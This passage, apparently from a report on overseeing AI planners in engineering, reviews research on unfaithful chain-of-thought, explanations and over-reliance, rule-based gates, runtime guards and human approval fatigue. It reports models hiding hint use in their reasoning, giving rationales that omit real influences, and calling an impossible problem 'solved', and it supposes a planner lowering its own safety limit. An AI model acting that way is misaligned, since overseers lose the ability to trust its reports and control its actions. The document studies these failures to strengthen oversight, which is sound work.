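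To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to the question, such as a remark that points to a wrong answer. They then check whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) traces such tests to Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, who both found that models often followed hints without mentioning them. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when the reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested used a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

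More recently, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple hints with complex ones, which a model has to work through before it can use them. All eleven models sometimes concealed their use of a simple hint, some about ten times as often as others. They rarely concealed their use of a complex hint, with one clear exception. A model that has to write down its working to solve a problem has less opportunity to hide it.

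Written reasoning is therefore more reliable for seeing how the planner worked through a difficult calculation than for seeing what simple things influenced it. If the job file mentions that the customer is waiting, that remark might lead the planner to favour welding without appearing in the written reasoning.

Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasoning to support each answer.

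*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) is closer to engineering decisions. The researchers changed details of a scenario, then checked whether the model's decision changed and whether its rationale mentioned the detail. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, left out some factors that had changed their decisions and stressed others that had little effect. Between 92% and 100% of their initial rationales appealed to expected value, so that reason was almost no help in predicting what would change a particular decision. The researchers caution that a model can name a changed number more easily than a change in wording, so the omissions do not prove that models are especially unaware of the effects of wording.

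An engineer can use the same method without access to the model's internals. If the planner's stated reason for welding at 92 °C is the steel's low carbon content, the engineer can enter a high carbon content and run the planner again. If it still recommends welding at that temperature, the carbon content was probably not the reason.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes, which could make even an unfaithful explanation useful. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their joint performance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) still presents this as a general risk of explanations.

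Two experiments from 2026 measured the effects on right and wrong advice separately, and they disagree:

| Experiment | Explanation | Followed the AI when it was right | Overcame the AI's error when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| | Yes | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | No | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | Yes | 89.2% | 47.5% |

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations helped people accept good advice. People rejected bad advice slightly less often with explanations, but that difference could be due to chance. Suppose these rates applied to 1,000 welding proposals, 950 of them sound. Explanations would save time by leading engineers to accept about 45 more of the sound proposals, but they would not make the work safer, because engineers would still accept about 30 of the 50 bad ones.

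*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations from a language model raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% and helped people whether the advice was right or wrong. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. The model's explanations may have worked well because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step against the text. A welding engineer, however, cannot check a claim about how steel cools from the planner's argument alone.

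Other results are mostly less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and did not improve average accuracy.

Explaining an AI's predictions does not always help experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to be statistically significant. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reports a study in which explanations did help clinicians accept correct recommendations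 and reject incorrect ones.

Explanations can be especially persuasive when a proposal is surprising. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), people used an AI assistant to choose design parameters. One participant said that when a suggestion was unexpected, "having an explanation made it easier to accept". This helps if the AI has found something the designer missed. But if the AI is wrong, the designer's surprise may be the only warning, and an explanation could lead them to ignore it.

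Giving people something to check seems more promising. *Is That Clear?* cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers. However, *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in such studies look at the evidence behind the sources, and a link to the steel's certificate does not make anyone safer unless the engineer opens it.

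*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a different approach, evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one and defending it. For the weld, it would list the evidence for and against welding now, heating for longer and replacing the sensor. This also limits the planner's selection power, provided that the planner does not choose what is listed. However, people have to think harder, and some may prefer a simple recommendation.

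### A legal test of whether people can check

American law already makes the regulation of medical software depend partly on whether a professional can check its recommendations. Since 2016, software that advises health professionals has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so largely outside the control of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, such as glucose monitor readings. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result. It must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

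The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the earlier version without seeking public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criteria in other ways.

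To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and what inputs it needs. They should describe in plain language how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and identify any that are missing or unexpected. Showing how the software applied its logic also helps, for example by matching the patient's results to the criteria in a treatment guideline. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or a trade secret. To follow most of them, developers have to provide evidence that the professional can check, and a fluent justification would not be enough.

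The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion, because the professional probably has too little time to review anything. For example, if software predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems and meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to regulate it as a device. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency has still not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

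The guidance is more lenient about selection power. The FDA normally expects software to offer several options, but it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. Somebody has to decide that the other options are inappropriate, and a doctor who sees only one recommendation may not be able to tell whether that decision was right.

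The legal test also covers only whether the software is intended to make review possible. It does not ensure that anyone carries out the review, and the experiments on sources suggest that many people would not.

It is still a useful model for engineering. For the weld, the test would require the planner to show the sensor reading, the data on the steel, the relevant clause of the standard, the tests behind its cooling calculation and any information it lacked. The engineer would also need enough time to check them. If the engineer has only two minutes to decide because the steel is losing heat, the proposal fails the test even if the explanation is good.

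Medical software that fails the test counts as a device, and the FDA can then require the developer to show that it is safe and effective. Engineering firms could follow the same principle. If the approver cannot review each proposal, someone else would have to test the planner before anyone uses it and limit what it may propose.

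## Checking by fixed rules

A rule engine can check every proposal from the planner in the same way, which no engineer has time to do. It can reject a proposal or accept it as meeting a formalisation, the version of a requirement that a machine can check, but it cannot establish that the formalisation captures the requirement. At 92 °C, for example, the controller compares a sensor reading with a stored number, which does not show whether the steel at the joint is warm enough to weld.

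### Soundness, completeness and fidelity

Suppose the formalisation on the weld is "the sensor reads at least 100 °C when the arc starts". A check is sound if everything it admits meets the formalisation, and complete if it admits everything that does. A formalisation has fidelity if whatever meets it also meets the requirement. Each property can fail separately:

| Property | How it might fail on the weld | Result |
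|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The program rounds 99.6 °C up to 100 °C | It admits a weld that breaks the formalisation |
| Completeness | The program waits for 105 °C, to allow for measurement error | It blocks a weld at 102 °C that meets the formalisation |
| Fidelity | The sensor sits beside the heater, while the steel at the joint is at 85 °C | It admits a weld that meets the formalisation but not the requirement |

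Incompleteness wastes time but lets nothing dangerous through. Even a controller that blocked every weld would be sound. The other two failures can both lead to a cracked vessel, but engineers have better tools against the rounding error. They can test the program against the formalisation, and sometimes prove mathematically that the program is sound. These checks would not reveal the badly placed sensor, because in that case the program does exactly what the formalisation requires.

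Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, argues that nobody can in general prove that a formalisation captures a requirement stated in ordinary language. Engineers can support the formalisation by tracing each clause, trying test cases and having someone else write another one independently. An authorised person then has to accept it, and that acceptance is a recorded decision rather than a proof. The exception is a requirement that is already formal, such as a standard data format.

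### Choosing a check for each piece of work

Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, builds a framework on this distinction. It divides a job into units of work, each small enough for one arrangement to suit all of it. There are six arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the result comes from | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | AI produces it, and a fixed program admits or rejects it | Everything admitted meets the approved formalisation, if the program is sound |
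| Calibrated statistical gate | AI produces it, and the gate admits it if it scores above a threshold set on a sample with trusted grades | With stated confidence, the error rate among admitted results is below a target, and the gate admits at least a stated share |
| Human adjudication | AI drafts it, and an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects it | No draft goes out without that person's recorded acceptance |
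| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person produces it and labels any AI material as advice | A person made the decision, and the AI's contribution is identifiable |
| Retained tool | An established program produces it | No AI output replaces the program's |
| No AI | Usually people produce it | No AI output contributed |

These arrangements cannot be ranked from weak to strong, because they guarantee different things. A deterministic gate's guarantee covers each result it admits, while a statistical gate's covers only a population of results as a whole. The two human arrangements guarantee who made the decision, but not that it was right. A deterministic gate may also leave more to chance than a statistical gate if its formalisation is narrower.

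Statistical gates need a lot of evidence. In the simplest case, engineers fix the gate in advance and then grade a sample of the results it admits. If 1% of admitted results were wrong, the chance of finding 299 in a row without an error would be just under 5%. So engineers need 299 correct results in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. The guarantee holds only for one recurring kind of job and one version of the AI model, so engineers must recalibrate the gate after a significant update. A one-off repair cannot have such a gate. Agreement among several AI models is no substitute, because their errors overlap. Tan cites a study that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

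To choose an arrangement, an engineer works through a series of questions and stops at the first "yes":

1. Does an established program already do this, with AI adding nothing worthwhile? Keep the program.
2. Is AI unable to help, or not permitted to? Use no AI.
3. Is it impossible or forbidden for AI output to become the result itself? A person decides, with AI advice.
4. Is there an approved formalisation and a sound, working checker? Use a deterministic gate.
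5. Is there an approved formalisation and a properly calibrated gate? Use a statistical gate.

If every answer is "no", an authorised person adjudicates the AI's draft. The checker in question 4 must already exist. If a team could write one but hasn't, it records that as a goal and sends the drafts to a person in the meantime. The framework also has a separate readiness status, under which the unit continues without AI until there is adequate evidence for every condition behind a guarantee.

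This procedure always gives an answer, but firms may differ in how they answer the first three questions and how they divide the job. The division can also leave gaps. For example, if a gate checks only the temperature and a reviewer checks only the shape of the joint, nobody checks that the steel is dry.

How the work is divided can matter more than which AI model does it. *RAC* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several divisions on 98 circuit-board design tasks with nine models. When the models wrote the coordinates of the components and wiring, an average of 23.2% of the boards passed every check. When the models supplied only general requirements and software made the layout decisions, 74.0% passed. The pass rate was highest, at 90.9%, when the models chose relations such as "this capacitor close to that chip", software calculated the coordinates, and independent checkers tested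 the finished board. The result supports using AI for interpretation and established tools for calculation.

### A wing spar

Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre segment of an aluminium wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. Of the job's 17 units, one had a deterministic gate, six kept established tools, four had a person adjudicate AI drafts, and six had a person decide with AI advice. None had a statistical gate, because a one-off study has no recurring jobs to calibrate it on.

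Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that draws the spar. The gate ran it, reopened the resulting file and made 23 checks, for example that each hole was within a thousandth of a millimetre of its place. The first attempt passed all 23. Before the study, Tan had tested the gate on 15 deliberately faulty spars, including one whose program printed the correct overall dimensions although a hole had moved, and the gate rejected every one. If the AI had failed three times, an engineer would have written the geometry and put it through the same gate. One success shows little about how often the model would succeed, as Tan acknowledges, so the assurance comes from the gate.

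The stress results were less clear. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a structure into thousands of small elements, and they trust the answer only if it hardly changes when they make the elements smaller. Tan had decided in advance that results from the medium and fine divisions must agree to within 5%. In the flanges, the spar's top and bottom plates, the stress measure rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a difference of 25.9% of the higher figure. Even that figure was 53% of the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, so a check on the stress value alone would have passed it. The evaluation program returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, and they went to human judgement. The same program passed the spar on buckling, where the calculations agreed.

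The problem was partly in how Tan had formalised the rule. It excluded the clamped end of the spar, where a misleading peak was likely, but a similar peak appeared at the other end, where the load enters. A later check found that the stress in the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2%. Redrawing the excluded zone then could have made the flange result look like a pass. Tan instead recorded the gap and left any better rule for a new version and a new run.

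The wing spar shows why a check needs an outcome for insufficient evidence as well as pass and fail. On the weld, the controller should block the arm whether the sensor is dead or reads 92 °C, but the two problems need different repairs. The study is weaker evidence about how well the framework would work in a firm. Tan designed it, approved the rules and judged the results, so nobody with a deadline was pressing for a pass. The study also did not measure whether the framework saved time.

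### Comparison with the old process

Tan also derives a formula for whether AI with a gate does better than the process it replaces. Take 1,000 jobs, of which the gate admits 800. Suppose the old process would have got 3% of those 800 wrong, or 24 jobs. If the gate is sound, all 800 AI results meet the formalisation, so the only bad ones are those where the formalisation misses the requirement. If that happens in 1% of them, 8 are bad, and the firm has 16 more good results than before. The other 200 jobs go to a fallback, such as an engineer who does them by hand. If the fallback does as well on them as the old process would have, they make no difference to the comparison. This leaves:

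gain = share admitted × (old error rate on the admitted cases − rate at which the formalisation misses the requirement)

| Miss rate | Calculation | Gain | Per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.01) | +0.016 | 16 more good results |
| 3% | 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.03) | 0 | No change |
| 5% | 0.8 × (0.03 − 0.05) | −0.016 | 16 fewer good results |

The AI's error rate does not appear in the formula, because the gate rejects results that break the formalisation. It still matters indirectly, because a worse model gets fewer results admitted, which makes any gain smaller. The miss rate also depends on what the AI proposes. An AI that searches thousands of designs for the lightest one that passes is likely to find the places where the formalisation is too lenient, so a miss rate measured on human designs may understate the rate for the AI's designs.

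The formula assumes that each result clearly meets or fails the requirement, which excludes questions on which experts reasonably disagree. The jobs must also recur for the error rates to be meaningful, so Tan does not apply the formula to the wing spar. The old error rate must be the rate for the cases that the gate admits, which may be the easy ones. If people made errors in only 0.5% of those cases, a miss rate of 1% would leave the firm with 4 fewer good results per 1,000 jobs.

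The assumption that the fallback is as good as the old process may be wrong, because an engineer who takes over a rejected job may already have seen the AI's draft and been influenced by it. Asking the engineer to work on the job before seeing the draft helps, but does not guarantee that the assumption holds. If the error rate on the 200 rejected jobs rose by eight percentage points, the 16 extra errors would cancel the whole gain in the first row.

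If a gate is not perfectly sound, the firm must also subtract the rate at which admitted results violate the formalisation. But the miss rate is the hardest to obtain, and Tan accepts that it may be impossible to estimate exactly.

### A load in empty space

A calculation can be accurate and still solve the wrong problem. In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied software that decides where to put material inside a block to make the finished part as stiff as possible. An AI agent turns an engineer's written brief into a specification, and 13 fixed rules check it. A solver then does the calculation and issues a certificate if the result passes its numerical checks.

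Yang and Wang constructed one contradictory brief in which the load acted inside a region that had to stay empty. When they switched the rules off, the solver still converged on an answer that passed every numerical check. The part was about 380 million times as flexible as one designed from a corrected brief. The solver gives empty space a tiny artificial stiffness so that its equations have a solution, and in this calculation the empty space carried the load. When the rules are on, one of them blocks the brief before the calculation starts. The case was built to show how such a result can arise, so it can't be used to estimate how often such results occur.

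The researchers tested the rules by inserting one fault at a time into 47 correct specifications. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written for, but only 21 of 226 faults that changed what the engineer had asked for. They missed every force that was a thousand times too large and every reversed force, since a load that points up instead of down is still a valid problem.

The AI also made errors of this sort on its own. When it received 50 briefs and could not ask questions, it handled 44 correctly and delivered six wrong specifications as finished. All six passed every rule. In five it had guessed a missing fact, and in the other it had added solid supports that nobody requested. When it could ask questions, it got all 50 right. However, the answers came from a program that held the correct specifications, and 45 of the 59 questions concerned briefs that were already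 complete. An engineer would probably answer less accurately and lose patience with the unnecessary questions.

The AI's own report of success cannot replace a fixed check either. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which models received mechanics problems that had no solution. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved".

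### Translating a rule back into words

AI systems increasingly write the formalisations too. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) warns that a proof of something narrower than the requirement is worthless, yet passes every check. The claimcheck tool has one model translate the formal version back into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. For the weld, the translation would be "the sensor must read at least 100 °C when the arc starts". A careful reader might then notice that the requirement is about the steel, not the sensor.

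*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) adds another step, which formalises the English translation again and uses a logic program to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A difference suggests that the meaning changed in translation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a misreading in the first formal version can survive translation into English and back.

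Engineers have reason to be cautious about formal specifications written by AI. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that these specifications were worse than a non-formal method at predicting whether a program met its requirement. Back-translation, which restates a formal rule in ordinary language, can still draw an engineer's attention to a doubtful rule, but only an authorised person can accept the rule.

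### Guards that work during operation

The wing-spar gate checked a design before anyone used it, but an AI system that controls a moving machine needs checking while it runs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this arrangement is meant to limit the AI controller's authority, not to verify the controller. The AI may act only while the conditions that make its behaviour safe still hold.

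The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a robot arm is moving at half a metre per second towards an area where people stand. The monitor may need a tenth of a second to react, during which the arm travels 5 cm. If the arm then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds, it travels another 10 cm, so the monitor must switch at least 15 cm before the boundary. If the arm carries a heavier torch that doubles the braking time, the distance becomes 25 cm, so somebody has to update that figure whenever the torch changes.

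A guard can often work with a few simple measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that protection systems in nuclear plants monitor a few flows, temperatures and pressures instead of modelling the reactor core in detail. Engineers can also add guards in layers, so that if one fails, another can still act. However, each safety device brings its own hazards, which engineers must also analyse.

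Another option is to build a second component independently and compare its results with the first's. This probably makes the system safer, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply assuming that the two will fail independently. It is therefore hard to show how much safer the system is.

A guard is attractive because a firm could update its AI without repeating the safety argument, which would depend only on the guard. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cautions that this holds only under certain conditions, and that a widely used method of certifying such systems violates them. The argument could depend on the AI in ways that are hidden. For example, if engineers tested a guard with a planner that issues one command a second, the guard may be too slow for a new planner that issues fifty.

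In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system from the company MSBAI in which AI proposes, fixed rules can veto, and a validated physics calculation decides. They write that an AI "must never decide what counts as safe", and that its confidence in its own answer cannot serve as the check because it shares the model's blind spots. That is a sound reason for an independent check, but people still decide what counts as safe when they choose the limits and the problem to calculate. The physics does not settle this, as the load in empty space shows.

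### Who owns the rules

Tan treats approving a formalisation as a decision for which someone is accountable, because a single approval can apply to many later cases. Whoever approved "at least 100 °C at this sensor" set one condition for every weld the robot will make, including welds on vessels not yet designed. Each formalisation has a stated scope, a version number and a recorded approval, and when it changes, engineers must re-evaluate every gate that depends on it. The framework does not specify who should have the power to approve formalisations or who has the legal duties.

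Someone also needs to be responsible for default settings. In Yang and Wang's system, the engineer accepts a specification that includes how finely the software divides the part for calculation. In all 14 sessions that produced a design, the software then used a division two to eight times finer. The finer division also changed how much the software smoothed the shape, so the software solved a somewhat different problem from the one the engineer had accepted. The logs recorded the change, but nobody had approved it. Yang and Wang recommend that the engineer accept the actual settings before release.

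For the weld, the welding engineer could approve the formalisation and a control engineer could program it, and neither the planner nor the operator would be able to edit it. An AI system could draft a better version, but it should not be the only source of both the weld plan and the check. If it misreads the standard, the same mistake may appear in both, and the plan would then pass the check. Even a proof that the program is sound would not reveal the mistake.

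Changing the limit from 100 °C to 95 °C affects every later weld, so it needs evidence about every steel and thickness the rule covers. Setting the rule aside for one weld is a waiver, which is a separate power.

The owner of a rule is likely to hear more about what it wrongly blocks than what it wrongly admits. Workers complain when the controller blocks a good weld, but a bad weld that it admits may not crack for two years. An owner who responds only to complaints will gradually loosen the rule. Testing a random sample of the admitted welds would correct this bias and let the firm estimate the miss rate in Tan's formula.

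Clear ownership makes it easier to trace a failure to the person who could have prevented it. If the sensor is in the wrong place because the formalisation allowed it, that person is the welding engineer who approved the formalisation. If the program rounds 99.6 up to 100, it is the control engineer. If the planner lowered the limit itself, it is whoever gave the planner's account permission to write to the controller.

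## Human approval

A weld plan that passes every fixed rule still does not start the robot until someone releases it. Approval is the recorded act by which an identified, authorised person releases a proposal for use. Several weaker acts resemble it, and on a screen each may take one click or none:

| Act | On the weld | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | A message tells the engineer that the planner has changed the plan | None on the work |
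| Acknowledging | The engineer clicks "seen" | Shows that the message arrived |
| Reviewing | A colleague checks the cooling calculation and writes comments | Informs whoever decides |
| Failing to object | The robot starts in ten minutes unless the engineer cancels | The work goes ahead without a decision |
| Approving | The engineer releases version 7 of the plan for this seam | The work may start |

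If the engineer is at lunch and doesn't respond, a plan that needs approval waits, but a plan that needs only the absence of an objection goes ahead. The second arrangement is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It gives the engineer a chance to stop the work, but nobody should later treat the engineer's silence as consent.

An approver who can only accept or reject a plan has little influence over it, even when the choice is genuine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) distinguishes a person who can only let a process finish or halt it, a person who makes one real choice at the end, and a person who contributes throughout. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is in the first position. The paper describes this role as crucial for safety, but one in which people are especially prone to fatigue, excessive trust in the machine and reluctance to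 intervene. Involvement throughout makes the process easier to understand but responsibility harder to attribute. A firm could let engineers shape the plan early and still keep one separate approval at the end.

### What makes approval a real decision

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out how to divide software security work between AI and people. The framework lists conditions under which human review is worth having and pairs each with something a firm can measure. For the weld, they can be adapted into five:

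| Condition | On the weld | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The engineer could plan this weld without the planner | Working unaided, the engineer misses faults that a colleague has planted |
| Independent information | A second thermometer and the steel's certificate | Everything the engineer reads comes from the planner |
| Time | 20 minutes for a plan that takes 20 minutes to check | Most approvals take two minutes |
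| Power to refuse without penalty | A refusal does not count against the engineer's targets | Nobody refuses plans, although some turn out to be wrong |
| An exact record | Version 7, this seam, this steel, valid until Friday | Nobody can tell which version the signature covers |

Formal power to refuse approval is easy to grant, but an engineer whose bonus depends on delivery dates stands to lose money by using it. Chiodo and colleagues cite work by Sterz and others in which effective oversight depends on the overseer's intentions and self-control, as well as their understanding and power. Chiodo and colleagues also include a lack of courage and unsuitable workplace demands in their list of failures.

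Companies that use AI heavily already lack time to review all its output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produce. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's software teams responded by looking for the least human review that does not increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. That is reasonable where mistakes appear quickly and the team can reverse them. A firm that cut its review of weld plans in the same way might see no increase in failures for two years and wrongly conclude that the cut was safe.

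The record matters because people tend to apply an approval to more than the reviewer approved. If the planner raises the welding current after the engineer signs, the signature no longer covers the plan. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, recommends that a decision record identify the policy applied, the state of the evidence and the authority under which the reviewer acted. For the weld, the record would include the plan, the version of the welding standard, the thermometer reading and the engineer's appointment.

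### How approval decays

People check less when a machine is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and complacency is the loss of attention that comes from trusting the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. According to Ghanem, they found the effect in experts as well as novices, and training and instructions did not remove it. Attention recovered when the machine's reliability varied.

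The largest recent measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure had reached 97% by August.

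Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. The August report has stronger evidence from a test in which 1,053 people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% in long sessions. An AI classifier, a model that judges whether each command is safe and authorised, caught 89%. Anthropic published these figures to explain why the classifier would replace most permission prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier did better.

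Users were much more demanding about plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, and rejected 39% of them. Some of those rejections probably reflected taste rather than errors. Still, people seem to judge one meaningful plan more carefully than a stream of small commands.

Careful experts can also defer without noticing. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial from October 2026 in which 50 professional analysts studied data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Because both options were defensible, the trial measured influence rather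 than error, but an approver who adopts the AI's view this readily does not provide an independent check.

### From software to engineering

None of these studies tested engineers who approve physical work, and some differences favour the engineers. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times an hour, mostly for trivial and often reversible actions. A welding engineer sees fewer plans, signs each by name and knows that a bad weld could kill someone. Approving a weld plan is more like judging a coding agent's plan than approving its commands one by one.

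Expertise is not a reliable defence, however. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with assistance. Those readers were also doing work in which a missed case could be fatal.

The causes of the decline in coding, high volume and a machine that is usually right, also apply to welding, and AI planners will increase both. When a firm goes from five plans a day to eighty, its engineers' work becomes more like that of people who click through permission prompts. The exact percentages for coding should not be applied to welding, however.

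### Four hundred proposals a week

Suppose a planner produces 400 weld plans a week and 2% of them, or 8, are wrong. Over a 50-week year, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors would let 40 bad plans through, while reviewers who catch 30% would let 280 through.

Careful and careless reviewers have similar acceptance rates. If neither group rejects any sound plans, the careful reviewers approve 98.2% of all plans and the careless ones 99.4%. A manager who saw only those figures could not tell which group was reviewing carefully.

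A more accurate planner can also let more errors through if reviewers become less attentive. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1% but reviewers go from catching 90% of errors to catching 30%, 2.8 errors a week get through instead of 0.8. The planner's error rate would have to fall below 0.29%, about a seventh of the original, before fewer errors got through than at the start.

Checking all 400 plans properly, at 20 minutes each, takes 133 hours a week, more than three full-time engineers can do. One engineer working 40 hours has six minutes per plan.

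### Approving limits in advance

An authorised person can approve an envelope, or set of limits, instead of approving every plan. The envelope might cover welds on one grade of steel, 10 to 20 mm thick, preheated to 100 to 150 °C, in one robot cell, for the next 30 days. Plans outside these limits would still need individual approval.

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide which arrangement suits an action. Three actions by the welding robot come out differently:

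| Criterion | Moving the arm in an empty cell, torch off | Adjusting the current during a weld | Starting a weld with a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Low | High | High |
| Reversibility | The arm can move back | The metal has already melted | The metal has already melted |
| Time to decide | Enough for review | A fraction of a second | Enough for review |
| Verifiability by an independent check | Position sensor and fixed limits | Current meter and a tested range | Partial, since some cracks appear later |
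| Exposure to adversaries | Low | Low | Higher if the planner reads outside documents |
| Suitable arrangement | No individual approval | Envelope | Approval each time |

If there were no independent check of the new plan, Ghanem's rule would limit the planner to giving advice, and a person would both decide and act. In every case, only people may change the envelope, switch off a safeguard or accept the remaining risk.

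The framework is less settled for physical work than the table suggests. Ghanem describes reversibility as the defining property of an action inside an envelope, but the formal rule also allows a fast action that is hard to reverse, provided there is an independent check. Adjusting the welding current qualifies only under the formal rule. The difference rarely matters for software, where a backup can often restore what was lost. Ghanem acknowledges that physical systems need separate treatment because they often cannot undo an action. A cautious firm would allow the adjustment only within a range that test welds had shown to be harmless.

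An envelope saves time, but whether it is safer depends on its limits. Suppose it covers 340 of the 400 weekly plans, with errors spread evenly. Engineers approve the other 60 carefully and inspect one in ten of the 340 after welding, catching 90% of the errors they look at:

| Arrangement | Review hours a week | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Careful approval of all 400 | 133 | 0.8 |
| Hurried approval of all 400 | 40 | 5.6 |
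| Envelope whose limits stop no errors | 31 | 6.3 |
| Envelope whose limits stop 80% of errors | 31 | 1.4 |

Ghanem expects that, at high volume, checking a sample of the work done within an envelope will catch more errors than approving every action, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. Inspecting a tenth of the work finds at most a tenth of the errors, which is better than individual approval only if reviewers have become as inattentive as those in Anthropic's long sessions. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the envelope's limits. Sampling is still useful because the owner can see which errors recur and tighten the envelope.

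### Keeping reviewers independent

The remedy with the clearest support is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance. For the weld, the engineer would see the steel, thickness and joint, write down a minimum preheat temperature and a range for the current, and only then open the plan. If the engineer had written 100 °C and the plan gave 92 °C, the difference would be hard to overlook. This method takes longer, and nobody can redo the design of a whole turbine foundation before reviewing it, but an engineer can often estimate the few numbers that matter most.

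To test an engineer's attention, a colleague can plant a few deliberately wrong plans in the queue and count how many the engineer catches. The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how many faults the engineer misses. The variation may also keep engineers alert, consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's findings. The robot must be unable to run a planted plan, even if the engineer approves it.

Planted faults can still give too favourable a result, because the planner's own mistakes may be harder to see. Ghanem expresses this with a formula that engineers developed for redundant software. If *b* is the chance that the planner makes an error on a given job and *t* is the chance that the reviewer then misses it, the share of all jobs on which an error gets through is

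average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

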